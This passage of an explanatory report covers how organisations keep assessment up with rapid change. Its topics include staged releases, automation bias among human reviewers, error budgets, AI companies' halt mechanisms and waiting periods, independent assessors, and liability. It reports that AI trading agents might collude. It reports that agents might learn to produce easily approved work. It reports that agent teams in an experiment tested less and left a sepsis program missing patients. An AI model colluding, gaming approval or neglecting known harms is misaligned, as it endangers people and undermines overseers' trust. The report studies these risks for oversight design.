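The pause covered only one market. CME Group, which owns the exchange, reported that some shares kept falling while the futures recovered. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in three of those shares, but orders went to other venues, and Accenture's shares briefly traded at one cent. In June, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), regulators approved a five-minute halt across all US markets for any stock that moves 10% in five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee later thought the five-second pause had worked well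 but might be too short if major news broke.

AI could make such interactions more likely if many firms rely on similar models. The Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has warned that AI trading agents could amplify price swings by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is exploring "kill switches" for trading (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). In November, Jakubowski (2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that the agents might also collude.

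Other organisations can use a similar pause. A bank's patch installer could stop all installations whenever failed payments rose above a limit, even before anyone knew which patch had caused the failures.

### When the harm cannot be undone

The strongest reason to prefer trials to forecasts is that trials expose a solution to the real system, including parts nobody thought to model. But a trial that goes wrong does real harm. If a faulty patch on 5% of a bank's servers exposes customers' passwords, the bank can remove the patch but cannot make the passwords secret again. Starting with a small stage limits the harm only if the harm doesn't spread beyond that stage.

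An organisation can sometimes make harm reversible in advance, for example by backing up its data. It can also run a solution without acting on the results. A hospital could have new scheduling software produce timetables for a month while its staff kept using the old ones. This would expose impossible timetables at no risk to patients, but it would not reveal the queue of ambulances, because no patient would move any faster.

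The hospital has to look for severe and permanent harm before the trial, even if its forecasts are unreliable. It can then use the trial to learn about the less serious effects.

### The cost of waiting

Security patches create the opposite problem, because attackers can exploit a flaw while an organisation is still testing the patch. In the earlier example, an untested patch had a 1% chance of causing a £1 million outage, and each week of delay brought a 1% chance of a £20 million break-in. The table adds two staged releases, on the assumptions that the first stage reveals any fault in time, that an outage on 5% of the servers costs 5% as much as a full outage, and that attackers can get in until every server has the patch.

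| Plan | Average cost of outages | Average cost of break-ins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything at once | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Patch 5%, then the rest after two hours | £500 | £2,400 | £2,900 |
| Patch 5%, then the rest after a day | £500 | £28,600 | £29,100 |
| Test for a week first | £0 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

With these figures, the two-hour stage is the cheapest plan. A first stage stops being worthwhile after about eight hours, so waiting a whole day is worse than having no first stage. If attackers were not yet using the flaw, the bank could wait longer.

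Two hours would have been long enough to catch the fault in CrowdStrike's update, which the company withdrew after 78 minutes, but not a fault that appears only on payday. The bank could gain more time by blocking outside access to the vulnerable servers, if it can do without that access for a few days.

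## Which decision rules and responsibilities help assessment keep up?

A bank that tries a patch on 5% of its servers for two hours still needs someone to watch for failed payments and someone with the power to stop the installation. Organisations can set rules in advance on who approves a change, how many changes they allow and who is responsible for the results.

### Human sign-off

The simplest rule is that a person must approve whatever an AI system proposes. Amazon reportedly planned to require this for some code changes, though it denied this. The rule helps only if that person would notice a bad proposal. Automation bias makes this less likely, because people follow a machine's wrong advice and overlook problems the machine did not flag.

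Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, its users followed the advice about 65% of the time.

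Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
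| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These results may overstate how well sign-off catches system-wide effects. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them, but someone approving scheduling software is working from a proposal that probably never mentions ambulances.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 16% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. If the same held for code, and better AI cut the harmful changes in every 1,000 from 100 to ten, reviewers would miss three instead of 16. The organisation would be safer, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of the harmful changes.

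A reviewer can make results worse by overruling good decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

#### How agents wear down attention

AI agents ask for approval many times in one task, which also tires the people overseeing them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People lose the skill to judge a task when they stop doing it themselves, and they stop reading requests after approving hundreds of them. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Training an agent on these approvals may teach it to produce work that is easy to approve.

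Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. Organisations can also test human reviewers, as they can AI checkers, by planting known errors in the material they review. Airports, for example, insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

These measures take time, and tracking how long reviewers spend on each decision is a form of workplace surveillance. Some people also dislike systems that make them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that evaluating a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from developers' own reports, so it is still uncertain how quickly attention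 fades.

Checking everything is also a poor approach. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases.

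#### Single decisions and patterns

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone can correct a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many cases and can change the system.

Suppose an AI recommends 900 hospital discharges a month, and 10% of patients normally have to return. If a new version raises this to 13%, a doctor who approves 30 discharges a day will have about four patients return instead of three, and may never hear about them. Someone who tracks monthly returns will see them rise from 90 to 117, an increase that chance would very rarely cause. With many system-wide effects, each decision looks reasonable and the harm is visible only in the total. But systemic oversight finds harm only after it has started, and only in figures that somebody collects.

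#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could train its staff about automation bias and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything.

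The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Much of the software that causes system-wide effects, including most AI-written code, falls outside the high-risk categories.

### Error budgets

An organisation can also slow down changes when too many of them go wrong. Betsy Beyer, Chris Jones and colleagues describe Google's method in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A team sets a reliability target for its service and treats the unreliability this target allows as an error budget. When the team has used up the budget, it stops releasing new features until the service is reliable enough again.

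A service that must work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If 5% of releases fail, and each failure causes ten minutes of downtime, a release causes half a minute of downtime on average, so the team can make about 86 a month. A team that uses AI to release twice as many must halve either the failure rate or the length of each failure. The team can apply this rule without understanding the individual changes, and it ends the argument between people who want to release faster and those who have to repair the damage.

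The evidence is mainly accounts by engineers who use the method, without comparison groups. The budget covers only the harm that the team measures, so if a hospital measured only late operations, queues of ambulances would never count against its budget. The budget also cannot prevent a one-off disaster. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours, which would have used up nearly three years of a 43-minute monthly allowance at once. Managers can also lower the target to avoid a halt.

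### Safety cases and waiting periods at AI companies

AI companies face an extreme version of the problem, because they use each new model to help build the next. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has safeguards for them. Unlike an error budget, these commitments are meant to take effect before harm occurs, so they depend on tests that detect the capabilities in time.

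OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. If a hospital required one for scheduling software, the supplier would have to explain, with figures, why the recovery ward could cope, and the hospital could reject the software without proving it was dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it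 is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Lack of rigour has been a problem in aviation too. In 2006 a fuel fire destroyed a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. The fleet had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger.

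#### Anthropic's 14 days

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls this fixed delay an experiment, according to Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei also proposes a legally required waiting period for all frontier companies, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

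A fixed two-week wait is easy to check and does not depend on anyone's judgement of the model, but it only gives testers time to find problems that appear within those two weeks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed version, in which the wait begins when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The wait might have to get longer over time, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find.

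Forecasters have estimated how much such waits would slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) predicts that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These estimates are similar, but they only weakly confirm each other because both rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

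The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The effect of a pause can depend more on which work it stops than on how long it lasts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by six weeks, while other research continues, will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures don't measure how many more faults testers would find in the extra time, which matters most for assessment.

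### Rivals and attackers do not wait

A company that waits may lose ground to one that does not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Häggström replies that a company on course to cause a catastrophe should delay it whatever its competitors do, and calculates that delaying each of six more generations of models by 14 days would add up to less than three months. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

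How long a company can wait therefore depends partly on its lead over competitors. A company two months ahead could wait 37 days and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if it waited 126 days. The main argument for setting waiting periods by law is that companies covered by the same rule would not lose ground to each other by waiting.

Attackers will not agree to any such rule, so organisations usually exempt urgent work. The sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) lets a team release security fixes even when it has used up its error budget, and annawang would allow an auditor to approve early use of a model in an emergency. But an exemption removes protection from the changes people make in the greatest hurry. CrowdStrike's rule files, for example, were exempt from staged release. A short first stage would be safer than none, even for urgent changes.

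### Designs that limit the damage

Organisations can also arrange their systems to limit the harm from a bad change. Suppose a bank has eight payment servers, and one customer's unusual transaction crashes every server that handles it. If all customers share all eight, the transaction can stop payments for everyone. If the bank divides the servers into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to one pair, only a quarter of customers lose service.

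The bank can do better by using every possible pair of servers. Eight servers make 28 pairs, so only about 4% of customers have the same two servers as the customer who caused the crash. Another 43% lose one server but can still use the other. Colm MacCárthaigh of Amazon explains this method in *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*.

The calculation assumes that the surviving servers can handle the extra work. In Microsoft's outage they could not, because every server had the same defect. Separating a system into parts limits how far a failure spreads only if the parts do not share the weakness.

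Separation also uses up spare capacity. Suppose a hospital has two wards of ten beds each, and the number of patients who need each ward varies randomly around an average of eight. At least one ward will have more patients than beds on about 33% of days. If the wards shared their 20 beds, this would happen on only about 13% of days. The shared ward copes better with ordinary variation, but a solution that overfills it affects both groups of patients.

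Good boundaries also let people work without understanding one another's parts. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) compares such boundaries to contracts, in which each side relies on agreed inputs and outputs. But it adds that boundaries never completely hide what lies behind them, and that when hidden details cause a fault, people need to understand those details to find it. An organisation that relies on modular design still needs a few people who know how the parts fit together.

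### Assessors whom the proposer does not choose

Assessors may go easy on a proposer who could hire them again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

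This is unusually good evidence that the terms of an assessor's job affect the result. But it concerns honest reporting of something people already knew how to measure, so it does not show that independent assessors would foresee an effect nobody had thought of.

Some AI companies have begun to let assessors work inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four groups, and sets out procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest, resolving disputes and publishing results. Amodei wants such assessors to have access similar to an employee's, and reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Embedded assessors can find evidence that a company would not think to send them. But as long as the company decides whom to admit, the arrangement lacks the central feature of the Gujarat experiment,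 in which firms did not choose their auditors. The company also has to spend time on the assessors and trust them with confidential information.

### Liability and insurance

An organisation has more reason to check a change if it must pay for all the damage the change causes. In the earlier example, a firm skipped a £300 check because most of the £1,000 of expected damage would fall on other people. If the law made the firm pay for all of it, the check would be worth making, and nobody would have to tell the firm which check to use.

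This works poorly when victims cannot trace the harm. A patient whose ambulance arrives late is unlikely to learn that scheduling software contributed to the delay. The firm may also be unable to pay, or may have limited its liability by contract. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike, saying it had lost $500 million because of the company's 2024 update. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any damages in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of Delta's claims to proceed.

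Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as arguing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. Both think neither liability nor regulation is enough alone. One weakness of this standard for system-wide effects is that a victim must show what a careful company would have done, and the company can reply that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

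Insurers can give clients some incentive to improve their checks by charging less to those with better ones. But insurers depend on their clients not all claiming at once. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of an outage in a year, an insurer can plan for about ten claims. If they all use the same software, the insurer might face no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a day. Parametrix, a firm that analyses such risks, estimated that CrowdStrike's update cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

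### One owner for the whole system

Adding reviewers can make each of them feel less responsible, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

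In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar in AI agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted because catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. In some runs, one agent did all the work, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

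The teams usually missed more cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the gap was 59 percentage points. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and they were less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients. The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the ordinary team, averaged across five models, and how much of the improvement came from testing the program, finding problems and fixing them more often.

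| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious about their own parts. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

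The experiment has several limits. A team could catch more cases by treating more patients at greater cost, so a higher score may reflect a different choice between the two goals rather than a better program. The safety lead alone gave uneven results with two of the five models. In a second task, recommending news articles, combining the lead and the specification again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, and the teams included no people.

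The result still fits what happened at Boeing, where no one presented the MCAS software to the regulator as a complete function. A hospital could make one person responsible for how new software affects patients from admission to the journey home. That person would need figures from the ambulance service, and would also need the authority to delay the software even if operating theatre staff were pleased with it. The main drawback is that this person can become a bottleneck. They would soon fall behind if they tried to read every change, so it makes more sense for them to test how the parts work together.

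### What leaders need to know themselves

Leaders can leave much of the assessment to such an owner if they choose the right person. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. Leaders can check most of these without understanding the software, for example by asking when the owner last delayed a change and what happened to the owner's career afterwards.

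Judging the owner's knowledge is harder. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can compare the experts' arguments, credentials and interests, and see whom other experts support, but Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence. For example, most people cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can watch the sky on the day to check an expert's prediction.

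This requires many predictions that a leader can check, such as how many ambulances will be waiting outside the hospital in January. With only 20 predictions, an adviser who is right 80% of the time has about a 21% chance of getting at least 18 right, and would then look like one who is right 90% of the time. Records of rare disasters build up too slowly for this, so a leader has to judge advisers partly by their predictions about smaller, more frequent effects.

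Leaders also have to make the choices that expertise cannot settle. In the sepsis task, nobody, however skilled, could have met both goals, so someone had to decide how much to spend to save a life. OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* describes a group of internal safety leaders who review safeguards and make recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. To decide well, leaders need to know what each option puts at risk, who would bear the harm and whether anyone could undo it. If leaders do not make the trade-off, whoever writes the software will, perhaps without realising it.
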